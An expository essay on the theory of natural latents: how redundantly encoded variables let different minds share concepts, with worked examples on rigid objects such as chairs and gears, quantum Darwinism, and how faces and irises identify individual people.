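# Persons and physical objects as redundantly encoded latent variables

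## What it means for a variable to be redundantly encoded

The theory of natural latents is a mathematical account of when two minds that observe the same world must share a concept. John Wentworth and David Lorell, two AI alignment researchers, built it around redundancy, which means that some facts about the world appear in full in many separate places. An observer can work out a chair's position from almost any piece of it, and most people can recognise a friend from the face alone or from a voice on the telephone. Objects and persons are therefore obvious candidates for the theory. Its published examples are mostly gases, dice, coins and dogs, with a chair as the standard physical object, so applying it to an individual person is an inference.

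The practical question behind redundant encoding is when one mind's concept can be found in another mind's more detailed model of the same world. A cook who watches an oven thermometer and a physicist who simulates every molecule of the hot air both predict what the oven will do. The cook uses one number, while the physicist uses an enormous list of positions and velocities, and it isn't obvious that anything in the simulation corresponds to the cook's number. Researchers who want AI systems to share human concepts ask this question because people can only instruct or check an AI about things that its model of the world also contains. If the model has no counterpart for "person" or "tree", the AI may apply an instruction that mentions one to something else.

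The philosopher W. V. O. Quine popularised the pessimistic view that two models can agree on every testable prediction and have nothing in common internally. The evidence in *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) looks more encouraging. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down the possible meanings before hearing the word, and separately trained neural networks seem to arrive at similar internal representations. But these observations don't guarantee that two models will have anything in common internally, and Wentworth and Lorell set out to find such a guarantee.

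### Mediation and redundancy

Observables, usually written X1, X2 and so on, are parts of the world, or records of them, that an observer can look at. A latent variable, written Λ, is a quantity that is not directly observed but that a model uses to explain the observables. In a box of gas, X1 could be the positions and velocities of all the molecules in one small region, X2 the same for a region some distance away, and Λ the temperature.

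Entropy, written H, is the uncertainty about a variable, measured in bits. A fair coin has 1 bit of entropy, and a choice among eight equally likely options has 3. H(Λ | X) is the average uncertainty about Λ that remains after seeing X. Suppose Λ is the temperature of a gas with eight equally likely settings, and X is a thermometer reading. H(Λ | X) is 0 bits if the thermometer is perfect and 1 bit if it only narrows the temperature down to two neighbouring settings.

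The theory puts two conditions on a latent:

- **Mediation:** the observables are independent of one another once the latent is known. In symbols, P(X1, X2 | Λ) = P(X1 | Λ) · P(X2 | Λ). Whatever X1 and X2 have to do with each other, Λ accounts for it.
- **Redundancy:** each observable alone is enough to determine the latent. There are functions f1 and f2 with Λ = f1(X1) = f2(X2), so that H(Λ | X1) and H(Λ | X2) are both zero, or nearly zero in the approximate version.

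A latent that satisfies both conditions is a natural latent. The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Each region holds so many molecules that its state alone is enough to estimate the temperature precisely, so the temperature is redundantly encoded. Distant regions are also independent given the temperature, because collisions quickly scramble anything else they might have had in common. Neighbouring regions are not, because molecules cross between them and they affect each other directly.

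Mediation is a condition on an agent's probability model. One reader of the theory objected that, under deterministic physics, molecules in a sealed box keep traces of their shared history, which a computer with unlimited processing power could detect. Regions of the box are independent given the temperature only for an observer who can't follow those traces, which is true of every realistic observer.

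A drawing game in *Natural Latents: The Concepts* (2024), an informal essay on the theory, helps show why the definition needs both conditions. Alice draws random green and purple lines, copies only the green ones and sends the copy to Bob, who adds random purple lines of his own. The green lines are a natural latent between the two pictures because both pictures contain all of them and the purple lines in one are independent of those in the other. Alice's whole picture would also mediate, but it isn't redundant because nobody can recover her purple lines from Bob's picture. The number of green lines would be redundant, but the pictures would still be correlated given that number because it leaves out where the lines are.

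The natural latent depends on which parts of the world are the observables. For example, suppose two pistons of equal radius push against each other and contain gas at different temperatures and densities. If the observables are regions of gas inside one piston, the natural latent is the temperature, pressure and density of that gas. If the observables are the two pistons, the natural latent is only the pressure, since that is all they share.

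### Why any mediator determines any redundant variable

The central theorem is that, for two latents Λ and Λ′ over the same observables, if Λ satisfies mediation and Λ′ satisfies redundancy, then Λ determines Λ′, meaning that anyone who knows Λ can work out Λ′. *Natural Latents: The Math* (2023), an earlier and more technical essay, compares Λ to a pipe between X1 and X2. Information that is present in full at both ends must have gone through the pipe, so it can also be read there.

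Suppose there are two observables, X1 and X2, and let Λ′ be the answer to whether the gas is hotter than 50 °C. Either observable alone determines Λ′, so the answers computed from X1 and X2 always agree. Mediation makes X1 and X2 independent given Λ, so the two computed answers are also independent given Λ. If some value of Λ left both yes and no possible, the computed answers would sometimes differ. Since they always agree, each value of Λ must leave only one answer possible, which means that Λ determines Λ′.

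Two natural latents Λ and Λ′ over the same observables therefore carry the same information. Λ is a mediator and Λ′ is redundant, so Λ determines Λ′. Since Λ′ is also a mediator and Λ is also redundant, Λ′ determines Λ too. Each is a function of the other, just as a temperature in Celsius fixes the temperature in Fahrenheit and vice versa. The two agents may use different symbols or units, but it is possible to translate between their latents without loss.

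By the same reasoning, a natural latent is the smallest mediator and the largest redundant variable, since every other mediator contains at least as much information as it does, and it contains everything in any other redundant variable. Wentworth and Lorell take this as a reason to expect many kinds of mind to end up using natural latents. A system with limited memory can use the smallest summary that still predicts, and a system that can't rely on any particular input can use the most that it can learn from whichever input it gets. They offer this as an intuition and do not prove it.

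### The guarantee and its converse

Only one agent needs a natural latent for translation in one direction. If Alice's latent is natural and Bob's is any latent that mediates between X1 and X2, then by the theorem Bob's latent determines Alice's. In the oven example, if the physicist's variables fully explain how distant regions of air are related, then the temperature is a function of those variables, whether or not the physicist has a word for it.

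Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that no other kind of latent gives Alice this guarantee. Suppose Alice's latent mediates and she wants it to be a function of whatever mediator Bob picks. Bob could pick X1 itself, which mediates because once X1 is known, it has no uncertainty left that could be correlated with X2. So X1 must determine Alice's latent. Bob could also pick X2, so X2 must determine it as well. Together these are the redundancy condition. We have to assume that Alice's latent mediates, because a constant is a function of anything Bob might pick but explains nothing.

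The guarantee requires the two agents to divide the world into the same observables and assign the same probabilities to X1 and X2, although they may disagree about everything else. It also requires Bob's latent to explain the whole relation between X1 and X2, so Bob's model can't be a loose collection of correlations.

Exact agreement on predictions is a strict requirement, and the obvious way to relax it fails. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) gives a counterexample with two agents and a channel whose input and output are each a million bits long. One agent is almost certain that the output copies the input, and the other that the output is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's hypothesis a probability of about one in 2⁵⁰, so around 50 bits of evidence would turn either agent's beliefs into the other's. Yet for the first agent the input is very nearly a natural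 latent, containing a million bits, while for the second the natural latent is empty because the input and output share almost no information.

So two agents' predictions can be close, relative to the system, by the usual information-theoretic measure, while their concepts are as far apart as they could be. This is a gap in the theory, but it is weaker evidence that actual minds diverge in this way, because these two agents hold opposite views about how the channel works, and two minds with broadly similar experience of chairs probably don't. An addition to the essay narrows the gap a little by showing that one way of constructing the latent, which resamples each observable from the others, does carry over between agents with similar predictions, though the bound gets worse as the number of observables grows.

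A reader of *The Concepts* objected that someone who knows to look at fur, bark and genome already has the concept "dog", so a definition that starts from those features assumes what it was meant to explain. The reply was that clustering algorithms routinely solve problems with this kind of circularity. They guess the groups, estimate what each group is like, then revise the groups, and there are usually only a few stable solutions. This doesn't settle which features to use. The hope is that many different choices of features lead to the same cluster, but that is itself a claim about redundancy and needs to be checked case by case.

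### Approximation, and a case with no natural latent

Hardly anything outside mathematics satisfies the conditions exactly. Wentworth and Lorell therefore measure how far a latent falls short, in bits. The redundancy error is the largest uncertainty about the latent that remains after seeing any one observable. The mediation error measures how much correlation among the observables the latent leaves unexplained. For two observables the theorem then becomes an inequality:

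H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ mediation error + 2 × redundancy error

The worked example is a coin of unknown bias, with every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely beforehand. Carol flips the coin 1,000 times and takes the median, which is whichever of heads or tails came up more often. Then she does the same with a second batch of 1,000 flips. The bias is the mediator Λ, with zero error because the flips are independent given the bias. The median of the first batch is the redundant variable Λ′. The first batch determines Λ′ exactly, and the second nearly does, leaving an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty.

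A rough calculation explains that figure. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03, so the two medians are in doubt only if the bias lies within about 0.03 of one half, which covers about 6% of the possibilities. The uncertainty is about 1 bit inside that band and almost zero outside it, so the average is about 0.06 bits. Putting 0.058 into the inequality gives a bound of about 0.12 bits on the median's uncertainty for someone who knows the bias. The factor of 2 is larger than necessary here because one of the two redundancy errors is zero. Counting the errors separately lowers the bound to 0.058 bits.

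The median is redundant but isn't a natural latent, because it leaves out some of the information that one batch gives about the other. Even if Carol knows that most flips in the first batch were heads, learning that 900 were heads would still lead her to expect about 900 in the second. The coin's bias, to the precision that either batch allows, is a better candidate.

With only three single flips of the same coin, the bias still mediates, but one flip is nowhere near enough to estimate it. No other latent is both a mediator and redundant. A redundant latent must be recoverable from the first flip alone, which has only two outcomes, so the latent is either a constant or a relabeling of that flip. A relabeling isn't redundant because the other flips don't determine the first. For example, if every bias is equally likely beforehand, seeing heads on the second flip raises the probability of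 heads on the first only to 2/3, leaving about 0.92 of the original 1 bit of uncertainty. A constant is recoverable from any flip, but it doesn't mediate because it explains none of the correlation among the flips.

By the same calculation, that correlation comes to only about 0.2 bits across all three flips. An error of 0.2 bits is therefore as large as all the information the flips share, so the size of an error in bits means little unless it is compared with the amount of information at stake.

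A latent that can't be determined from a single observable can sometimes be determined from many. One roll of a die of unknown bias reveals little about the bias, but any 999 out of a thousand rolls give almost the same estimate of it. Such a latent satisfies weak redundancy, which means that it can still be determined when any one observable is left out. *Natural Latents: The Math* started from this condition and called it "insensitivity". Weak redundancy suits the general properties of dogs, for instance, because a single three-legged dog is a poor guide to how many legs dogs have, while the average over thousands barely changes when any one of them is left out. With only two observables, the weak and strong conditions are the same, since leaving one out leaves exactly one.

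The central theorem still holds under weak redundancy, but its error bound grows with the number of observables. Grouping the rolls into two halves of 500 and treating each half as a single observable usually gives a much tighter bound. The exact tally of all 1,000 rolls is a worse latent than the estimated bias because it is too precise. Anyone who has the tally and 999 of the rolls can find the last roll by subtraction, so the rolls are not independent given the tally, and mediation fails. Even weak redundancy excludes information that exists only in all the parts together, and critics of the condition object to this.

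### Exact likeness, identity and persistence

These results all concern the values of variables. Two agents with natural latents agree on how hot the gas is and, if the theory extends that far, on where a chair stands and what a person is like. Philosophers distinguish this kind of agreement from strict identity. The essay *Identity & identities* separates qualitative identity, which is only exact similarity, from numerical identity, the relation that everything has to itself and nothing has to anything else. Numerical identity is transitive (if A is B and B is C, then A is C) and obeys Leibniz's Law (if A is B, whatever is true of A is true of B).

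Two chairs from the same production line can have exactly the same shape, colour and weight. A latent that encodes only those features has the same value for both, no matter how many parts of each chair it can be inferred from. Position distinguishes the chairs at any one moment, because they can't occupy the same place, but their positions at one moment don't determine which of them was in the shop window yesterday.

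That last question is about persistence, the existence of one and the same thing at different times. For persons, the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2011) illustrates it with a 50-year-old woman who may have little in common with the 15-year-old girl she used to be. An answer would give necessary and sufficient conditions for the two to be one person. How anyone can tell that they are the same person is a question about evidence, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* warns against confusing the two questions. If a criminal's fingerprints are just like yours, a court has to weigh that as evidence, but this doesn't settle what it takes for you to persist through time.

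Observables in the theory can be separated in time as well as in space, so the girl can be X1 and the woman X2. Her genome would then be a good candidate for a redundant variable, since a laboratory could read almost the same sequence from either. The match would be strong evidence that they are one person, but an identical twin of the girl, tested at 50, would match almost as well.

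## The case that a rigid object is defined by a shared shape and a shared position

A wooden chair is an easier test for the theory than a person, because its parts stay at the same distances from one another as it moves. Wentworth and Lorell describe the chair as having two natural latents. Its pose (its position and orientation) is natural over its parts at one time, and its geometry (the arrangement of its parts relative to one another) is natural over its states at different times. On their account, these two latents make it coherent to treat the chair as a single rigid body, and doing so becomes less useful as either one fails, for example when the chair breaks.

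### The pose, over parts at one time

Let X1 be the position and orientation of a piece of a chair's seat, and X2 the position and orientation of a piece of its back. Redundancy holds because anyone who knows the chair's geometry can work out where the rest of the chair must be from either X1 or X2, and both give the same answer.

Mediation holds if the two pieces have nothing in common beyond the pose. In a perfectly rigid chair, the pose and the geometry together determine the position of every piece, so no variation remains to be correlated. The pieces of a real chair also vibrate slightly, and people usually model these vibrations as independent.

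Both steps depend on background knowledge. Redundancy requires knowing the geometry, because someone who doesn't know the chair's shape can infer little from one piece of wood about where the rest of the chair is. Mediation requires holding sound and heat fixed. If someone knocks on the seat, a wave travels through the wood and relates the vibrations of the seat and the back in a way that the pose doesn't explain. A warm seat also makes a warm back more likely. Wentworth and Lorell respond that the pose is natural *given* the acoustics and the temperature, which they consider legitimate as long as it is clear what the background is.

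The guarantee of translation then covers only agents who hold the same background fixed. This condition is easy to meet for ordinary purposes, since the vibrations are much too small to see. But an engineer who studies how the chair carries sound needs a model that includes more than a pose.

### The geometry, over time

Now let X1 be the state of the whole chair on Monday and X2 its state a month later. The geometry is redundant because either state is enough to determine the relative positions of the parts. It mediates if people have moved the chair so much in between that its position on Monday no longer helps predict its position a month later.

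Wentworth and Lorell give a general version of this for systems that change at random from step to step. If one component of the state almost certainly stays the same over some period while the rest gets thoroughly scrambled, that component is approximately a natural latent between the earlier state and the later one. For the chair, the geometry stays the same and the pose gets scrambled.

Whether geometry alone is the natural latent depends on how the object moves. A seat bolted to the floor of a lecture hall keeps both its shape and its position, so its position on Monday perfectly predicts its position a month later. The geometry is still redundant over time, but it no longer mediates between the seat's states at different times, so the natural latent is the geometry and the position together. Even though the moon moves, Strasberg observes in *Redundant Records of the Past* (2026), a paper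 on how physical events leave records, that anyone who knows its initial conditions can accurately predict where it will be and where it has been. Its orbit therefore belongs in the latent too.

The bolted seat also raises the question of where an object ends. The left half of a chair has a lasting shape and a pose that can be read from any piece of it, so it meets the conditions as well as the whole chair does. An obvious fix is to define the object as the largest collection of parts that share one pose. This works for a chair that people carry from room to room, because the floor stays behind, but a bolted seat shares its pose with the building, so the definition would count the whole building as the object.

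The conditions also admit things that aren't solid, such as a logo that a spotlight projects onto a wall. Any patch of the logo shows where the whole logo is, and the shape stays nearly the same as the beam moves. This is only a minor problem for a theory of which concepts minds will share, since people do keep track of such logos. But it suggests that the two latents describe what it takes to behave as a unit, and that a material object must meet some further condition.

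### The gear and the resampling test

An earlier essay, *Abstractions as Redundant Information*, made the same point with a gear spinning in a gearbox. The gear's rotation speed is a good concept because an observer can estimate it from any small patch of metal and use it to predict how every other patch is moving. In the essay's example, each patch has about a hundred atoms, and the observer estimates the speed by averaging the atoms' motion around the gear's centre.

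A rough calculation suggests that the patches need to be larger than the ones in the essay. At room temperature an iron atom jitters at about 200 metres per second in any one direction, so the average velocity of a hundred atoms is still off by about 20 metres per second. That error is larger than the speed of the rim of a gear with a radius of 5 cm turning 3,000 times a minute, which is about 16 metres per second. A cube of iron one micrometre across contains nearly a hundred billion atoms, which brings the error below a millimetre per second. The example therefore works for patches that are still far too small to see.

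The essay also gives a test for finding redundant information without guessing in advance what it is. The test consists of redrawing one variable from its probabilities given all the others, then repeating this many times with different variables. Information that exists in only one variable disappears the first time that variable is redrawn, while redundant information survives because the new value has to agree with the other variables, which still contain it. If a patch of the gear is redrawn, for example, its atoms get new random jitters but the same average rotation.

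The simplest case is a coin flip and a written record of it. If the record is always right, redrawing either one given the other returns the original result, however many times this is repeated. If the record has a 10% chance of being wrong, each redraw may introduce a mistake that the next one copies. After about ten redraws, the coin matches its original result only about 55% of the time, barely better than chance, so only perfectly redundant information survives a long run of redraws.

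Physical objects have many records, all of them imperfect. Suppose people measure a stick 10,000 times, with an error of 1 mm each time. One round of redrawing the length and then all the measurements shifts their average by only about 0.01 mm, and a hundred rounds shift it by about 0.1 mm. With four measurements, the shifts would be about 0.5 mm and 5 mm. A chair has far more than 10,000 visible patches, so its position would change little even over a very long run of the test.

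The essay's main result connects this test to mediation. If each piece of the gear interacts directly only with its neighbours, then pieces that are far apart are independent given everything that survives resampling. Suppose one piece of metal is surrounded by many nested layers. Any information about that piece that is relevant to distant metal has to pass through every layer, so it can be computed from each layer separately. It therefore survives when any one layer is redrawn, because it can still be computed from the others. Since all the information that distant pieces share survives in this way, they are independent once it is known.

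This strengthens the case for rigid objects by removing the need to assume mediation separately. When influences are local, any information redundant enough to survive resampling also explains the correlations between distant parts. The proof is only a sketch that takes the number of variables to infinity, and according to the essay, it probably contains subtle errors that a mathematician could fix.

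A reader of *The Concepts* thought that this approach leaves out why gears matter to people. The reader argued that a good concept should be defined by what it allows someone to do, such as turning a whole gear by pressing on one tooth. A gear's rigidity makes this possible, and it also lets someone locate the whole gear from any part of it. The spotlight's logo can also be located from any patch, but pushing on a patch doesn't move it.

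### Two patches on a line

To see how good a natural latent a position is, suppose a chair can be anywhere along a 10-metre line, with every position equally likely. Two patches of the chair each reveal its position with an independent error that has a standard deviation of 0.1 mm. The latent is the true position, rounded to cells of some fixed width.

With cells 1 cm wide there are 1,000 possible values, so the variable holds about 10 bits. A reading from one patch leaves doubt about the cell only if it falls very close to a boundary. Averaged over the bell curve of errors, the doubt is equivalent to one full bit in a band 0.26 mm wide around each boundary and none elsewhere. The boundaries are 10 mm apart, so the redundancy error is 0.26 / 10, or about 0.03 bits.

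The mediation error is much larger. Someone who knows only the cell expects the second patch's reading to be anywhere in a 10 mm range. After seeing the first patch's reading, they can predict the second with an error of 0.1 × √2 = 0.14 mm. A normal distribution that narrow has the same entropy as a uniform distribution over 0.58 mm. The first patch therefore provides log₂(10 / 0.58), or about 4 bits, of information about the second that the rounded position does not.

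With cells 0.3 mm wide, there are about 33,000 values, or 15 bits. The boundaries are so close together that most readings leave some doubt about which cell is correct, and the redundancy error rises to 0.26 / 0.3, or about 0.9 bits. But within a cell, the true position varies by only 0.3 / √12 = 0.087 mm, which is less than the measurement error, so the two readings are only weakly correlated. With a correlation of 0.43, they share approximately −½ log₂(1 − 0.43²), or 0.15 bits, of information.

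| Cell width | Size of the variable | Redundancy error | Mediation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cm | 10.0 bits | 0.03 bits | 4.1 bits |
| 1 mm | 13.3 bits | 0.26 bits | 1.1 bits |
| 0.3 mm | 15.0 bits | 0.87 bits | 0.15 bits |

A redundancy error has to be judged against the size of the variable. An error of 0.87 bits would be far too large for the three coin flips, which share only about 0.2 bits, but the two patches share log₂(10,000 / 0.58), or about 14 bits. The 0.3 mm version leaves about 1% of that shared information unexplained, and a single patch reveals all but 6% of the variable. The 1 cm version is almost perfectly redundant but leaves nearly 30% of the shared information unexplained. The finer version is therefore the better natural latent, even though its redundancy error is about thirty times larger.

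For rounded positions, the two errors add up to at least about 1 bit at any cell width, because they depend only on the ratio of the cell width to the noise. Readings that are ten times more precise help by allowing cells ten times narrower, which adds 3.3 bits to the variable and leaves both errors unchanged.

The inequality for approximate latents limits how much two people can disagree. If both use 0.3 mm cells, the uncertainty about one person's cell given the other's is at most 0.15 + 2 × 0.87, or about 1.9 bits out of 15. If one person's grid is shifted by half a cell from the other's, the actual uncertainty is 1 bit, and they disagree only about the last fraction of a millimetre.

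### How much an observer has to see

A real pose has six numbers, and three points that don't lie on a line are enough to fix all of them if the observer knows the chair's shape and recognises which points of the chair they are. The first point fixes the position but leaves the chair free to turn around that point in any direction. With the second point fixed, the chair can only spin around the line through both, and the third point stops that spin.

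Almost any visible part of a chair is enough to determine its pose, but a small part determines it less precisely. If three marks are 1 cm apart and each is measured to within 0.1 mm, the tilt of the chair is uncertain by about 0.01 radians, or a little over half a degree. At the far end of a chair one metre long, this becomes an error of about a centimetre. Marks half a metre apart reduce this error to about 0.2 mm.

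Recovering an unknown shape takes more information, because a flat image has no depth. In *The Interpretation of Structure from Motion*, the vision scientist Shimon Ullman proved that three views of four points are enough to recover the points' three-dimensional arrangement, provided that the points are rigidly connected and don't all lie in one plane. The views are orthographic, like photographs taken from very far away, so distance doesn't make things look smaller. *A method of obtaining the relative positions of 4 points* (Longuet-Higgins, 1991) adds that the solution is unique only up to a mirror reflection, and extends the method to perspective views. The method tolerates small errors in the images unless the points are nearly in a plane or the views are nearly the same.

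Counting measurements and unknowns helps explain why this is enough. Each of the three views gives two coordinates for each of three points, measured from the fourth, which makes 18 measurements. The 15 unknowns are the nine coordinates of those three points in space and the six angles that relate the second and third views to the first. The three extra measurements act as constraints that independently moving points would almost never satisfy by chance.

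Ullman used rigidity to divide a scene into objects. His scheme takes the points of an image in groups of four, tests whether each group could be moving rigidly, and combines the groups that pass. It correctly separates any number of moving rigid objects and recovers their shapes without prior knowledge of what they are.

The theorem means that the choice of observables matters again for natural latents. The chair's geometry is redundant over complete three-dimensional states of the chair and over sets of three views, but not over single flat images, because no single image of an unfamiliar object contains its depth. Grouping views into threes is like grouping coin flips into batches that are each large enough to estimate the bias.

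### Why separate observers agree

When two people look at a chair from different sides, no photon enters both people's eyes. They agree about where the chair is because the light carries a huge number of copies of that information. Physicists study this under the name quantum Darwinism, the theory that people perceive those properties of a system that its surroundings record many times over.

Riedel and Zurek (2010), in *Quantum Darwinism in an Everyday Environment*, calculated how many copies of an object's position scattered light carries. They imagined a tiny sphere in a quantum superposition of two nearby positions, lit from one direction by the kind of light a hot body gives off. Which of the two positions the sphere occupies is one bit of information. They then calculated how much of that bit an observer could get from a given fraction of the scattered light. At first, each additional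 portion of light adds something new, but very soon a tiny fraction is enough for nearly the whole bit, and the rest only confirms it. The number of copies is the number of separate fractions that would each be enough alone, and it grows in proportion to time.

A microsecond of sunlight produces about 100 million copies of the location of a dust grain one micrometre across. This figure is only a rough indication, because the calculation assumes that the grain is much smaller than the wavelength of the light, which isn't true of a grain that size in sunlight. The result also depends on the light having a preferred direction, as sunlight and lamplight always do. Perfectly uniform light from all sides would produce no copies, because the location is recorded in the directions of the photons, and those would already be completely random.

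Agreement between observers follows from this redundancy. *Consensus About Classical Reality in a Quantum Universe* (Touil, Yan and Zurek, 2025) proves that if two observers each receive light containing nearly all the information about an object, they must have nearly all of that information in common. If each is missing 5%, they have at least 90% in common. The proof assumes that the different portions of light are related only through the state of the object, and that the remaining light is enough to remove any trace of superposition. In natural latent terms, the first assumption is mediation, and the requirement that each observer has nearly all the information is redundancy. The physicists don't make this comparison, but the two theories have the same structure here.

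Zhu, Salice and colleagues (2025), in *Observation of Quantum Darwinism and the Origin of Classicality with Superconducting Circuits*, tested the idea on a quantum processor. They used two quantum bits as the object and ten more as the light. Each of the ten interacted with the object but not with the others. The interactions were random and imperfect, so each left an imperfect record. As the number of recording bits increased from two to six to ten, the object's state, as inferred from the records, clustered more tightly around two definite alternatives. In a separate test with nine quantum bits, the team measured the information directly and found that it levels off as the theory predicts. Earlier experiments used photons and defects in diamond. All of these systems are small and purpose-built, so the experiments confirm the mechanism but don't show how well it describes a chair in a room.

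Strasberg doubts that this mechanism explains ordinary vision. In the calculations for very small objects, the records are tiny shifts in the phase of the light (the timing of its waves), which human eyes can't detect. Larger objects leave records that people can read, through ordinary optics, in the brightness and colour of the light from each direction. Many photons therefore still carry the same information about a visible object, but for a chair this is mostly because the chair is big. Strasberg also concludes more generally that redundant information is useful only to observers who can read it, which applies to natural latents too.

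Even records that everyone can read may all be wrong in the same way. *Quantum Darwinism through apparatus-mediated environmental recording* (2026) studies records that form indirectly, through a measuring device. An error in the device passes into every later record, so collecting more records doesn't remove it. Independent errors, like those in the two patches on the line, do average out. If both people look at the chair through the same distorting window, they may agree closely on the wrong position for it.

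### Nouns and verbs for rigid objects

If pose and geometry are what different minds can agree on, they are good candidates for what words refer to. Wentworth and Lorell's *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics* develops this idea into a toy model of nouns and verbs.

The model begins with a simulated teacup made of particles, in which the computer stores the position and orientation of every particle at every moment. Because the cup is rigid, its trajectory and geometry are enough to reconstruct this record. The trajectory is the path of a single reference particle and the way it turns. The geometry is where all the other particles are relative to that one. For 1,000 particles over 1,000 moments, the full record takes 6 million numbers, while the trajectory and geometry together take about 12,000.

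The trajectory is the cup's pose over time. It is natural over the particles, since someone who knows the geometry can infer the cup's path from the path of any one particle. The geometry is natural over moments far enough apart, provided that the cup moves unpredictably in between. If Alice and Bob make the same predictions about the particles and each has a variable that meets the conditions, their geometries carry the same information, and so do their trajectories.

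So far the model describes only one particular teacup, so it needs a second stage to explain how the word "teacup" can apply to all of them. In this stage, Alice notices that many of the objects around her have similar geometries and many have similar trajectories. Nouns for rigid objects refer to clusters of geometries, such as "teacup", and verbs refer to clusters of trajectories, such as "free fall". Once a learner has found the clusters, one example is enough to attach a word to a cluster, which fits how quickly children learn words.

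Wentworth and Lorell tested the clustering stage on a classic dataset of measurements from about 150 iris flowers. They ran a standard clustering algorithm twice from different starting points, treating the two runs as Alice and Bob. Each run's cluster labels held about 1.57 bits of information. Given one run's label, about 0.22 bits of uncertainty remained about the other's, within the theory's limits of 0.37 and 0.44 bits for the two directions. The two runs agreed on most flowers, but their predictions differed slightly, and the theory doesn't yet cover that difference. The data also had only four measurements per flower, which is much simpler than the shape of an object such as a teacup.

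The model has large gaps, which its inventors list. They prove nothing about rigid bodies, and they don't say which features of a shape should count when sorting shapes into clusters. The most important gap for individual objects is that the model doesn't separate one from another. It defines the geometry as whatever the states of all the particles have in common over time, so in a room with a teacup and a chair, the geometry is one variable that describes both shapes together. Ullman's scheme suggests a way to fill this gap, because it sorts points into objects by testing which of them move rigidly together. But it works only once something has moved, and it would count a cup that has always stood on the same chair as part of the chair.

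A few months later, *Interoperable High Level Structures* (2024) revised the account of words by distinguishing what many objects have in common from what many parts of one object have in common. Nouns suit the first kind of property, since studying one or a few mai tais closely reveals what nearly all mai tais are like. Adjectives suit the second kind, such as a car's colour, which any patch of its body reveals. The essay argues that nouns should carry over between different kinds of mind more reliably than adjectives do. "Red" depends on having eyes like ours, whereas a mind would have to miss a whole bundle of properties to confuse two kinds of object.

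The revision assumes that minds already agree on which individual objects there are. We therefore still need the chair's pose and geometry to identify it as an individual object before any noun can apply to it, and they can identify it only because its parts stay fixed relative to one another.

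## The case that a person can be identified from any of many observations

Anyone familiar with dogs can recognize one from its face, fur, genome, bark or collar. Wentworth and Lorell use this to argue that the answer to "is this a dog?" is a natural latent over the animal's features. Each feature is enough to answer the question, and once you know the answer, many of the features give little further information about one another.

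The remark is about what kind of animal it is, and extending it to one individual is an inference. A neighbour can tell from either the face or the bark that the dog at the gate is Rex, so the identity of a particular dog looks like a natural latent too, and so does the identity of a particular person. But almost anyone can tell from a bark that an animal is a dog, while only someone who has heard Rex before can tell that it is Rex.

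This section distinguishes three variables. The label, such as a name or an identity number, identifies the person. The profile is what the person is like, including memories, character and bodily traits. The location is where the person is at a given moment. Most of the measurements concern the label.

### How much information it takes to pick out one person

There are about 8.2 billion people, so picking out one of them takes log₂(8.2 billion), or about 33 bits of information. Suppose a face recognition test wrongly matches one stranger in a million. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a talk about tests at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports that Apple claims about this rate for the system that unlocks its phones. A search of the whole world with this test would return the right person and about 8,200 strangers. That leaves log₂(8,200), or about 13 bits,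 of doubt, so the face supplies about 20 of the 33 bits.

In a town of 10,000 people, only about 1% of searches would return a stranger along with the right person. Two candidates leave 1 bit of doubt and a single candidate leaves none, so the average doubt is about 0.01 bits. The label holds 13.3 bits in the town, so the same face leaves less than 0.1% of it undetermined, compared with 40% in the world.

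These figures assume that the test never misses the right person, which isn't true of any real test. If it misses the right person in 1% of searches in the town, nearly all of those searches return nobody and leave the full 13.3 bits of doubt. The misses add about 0.13 bits to the average doubt, more than ten times as much as the false matches do.

A stricter requirement is that no two people in a population match each other. Daugman's *Collision Avoidance on National and Global Scales* treats this as a version of the birthday problem, where a group of 23 people is more likely than not to include a shared birthday. If one comparison in a million gives a false match, a group of 1,177 people has about an even chance of at least one false match, because it contains about 692,000 pairs.

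The town has 50 million pairs of people, so about 50 pairs would match falsely. This is consistent with 0.01 bits of doubt, since 50 pairs means that about 100 of the 10,000 people have a lookalike. The redundancy error is an average over everyone, so a few lookalikes hardly change it. They matter much more to a government that wants to give each citizen exactly one identity number. India, for example, had to compare every new applicant with everyone already enrolled, for a population of 1.3 billion.

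### Faces, irises, fingerprints and DNA

To demonstrate face search, Grother added his own 2004 portrait to a database of 12 million other people, then used ten algorithms to search it for matches to other photographs of himself. The algorithms ranked the portrait first, with high scores, for photographs taken between 2003 and 2021, including one with his head turned by 90 degrees. A few photographs were still hard to match, and for one of them the portrait wasn't among the top 50 candidates.

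NIST (2019) found that, given good portraits, the best face recognition algorithms failed to rank the right person first in only about 0.1% of searches among 12 million people. Most of these errors came from ageing, facial injuries and poor images. For at least 5% of images, the right person often came first but with a score so low that a stranger's photo could have produced it. In 2024, one of the best algorithms in NIST's tests missed the right person 0.15% of the time, according to ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024).

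The rate of false matches depends on who is being compared. For one algorithm set to a nominal rate of 3 false matches in 100,000, Grother reports actual rates from 1 in 24,000 to 1 in 1,550 among men aged 20 to 35 from the same part of the world. For men from different parts of the world, the rate was often one in a million or lower. A search among 10,000 men from the group with the highest rate would return about six strangers, which leaves 2.8 bits of doubt, compared with 0.3 bits at the nominal rate. The calculation for the town therefore underestimates the doubt if most of its people have a common origin.

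Irises contain much more information than faces. John Daugman, a computer scientist at Cambridge, developed a method that turns the texture of an iris into a code of 2,048 bits. Nearby bits are correlated, so the code varies only as much as about 245 independent coin tosses. That is still far more than 33 bits, but two images of the same eye never match exactly, so the test has to allow for some differences.

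Codes from two different eyes disagree on about half their bits. The chance that 245 coin tosses give less than 30% heads is below one in a billion, so a program can match two codes that disagree on up to 30% of their bits and still almost never confuse two eyes. This tolerance for bad images in effect reduces the 245 bits of variety to about 30 bits of power to distinguish people.

Daugman reports that NIST confirmed these predictions by comparing 315,000 iris images from one population with 3.9 million from another. In these 1.2 trillion comparisons, the 30% limit gave about one false match in 2 billion, and a 28% limit gave one in 40 billion. At the stricter limit, searching everyone on Earth for a match to one eye would return an average of 0.2 strangers and leave about 0.2 bits of uncertainty about the person's identity.

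NIST chose two populations far apart so that nobody could be in both. In an earlier collection, many apparent false matches from iris recognition were correct. The labels were wrong because student volunteers had changed their names and come through several times.

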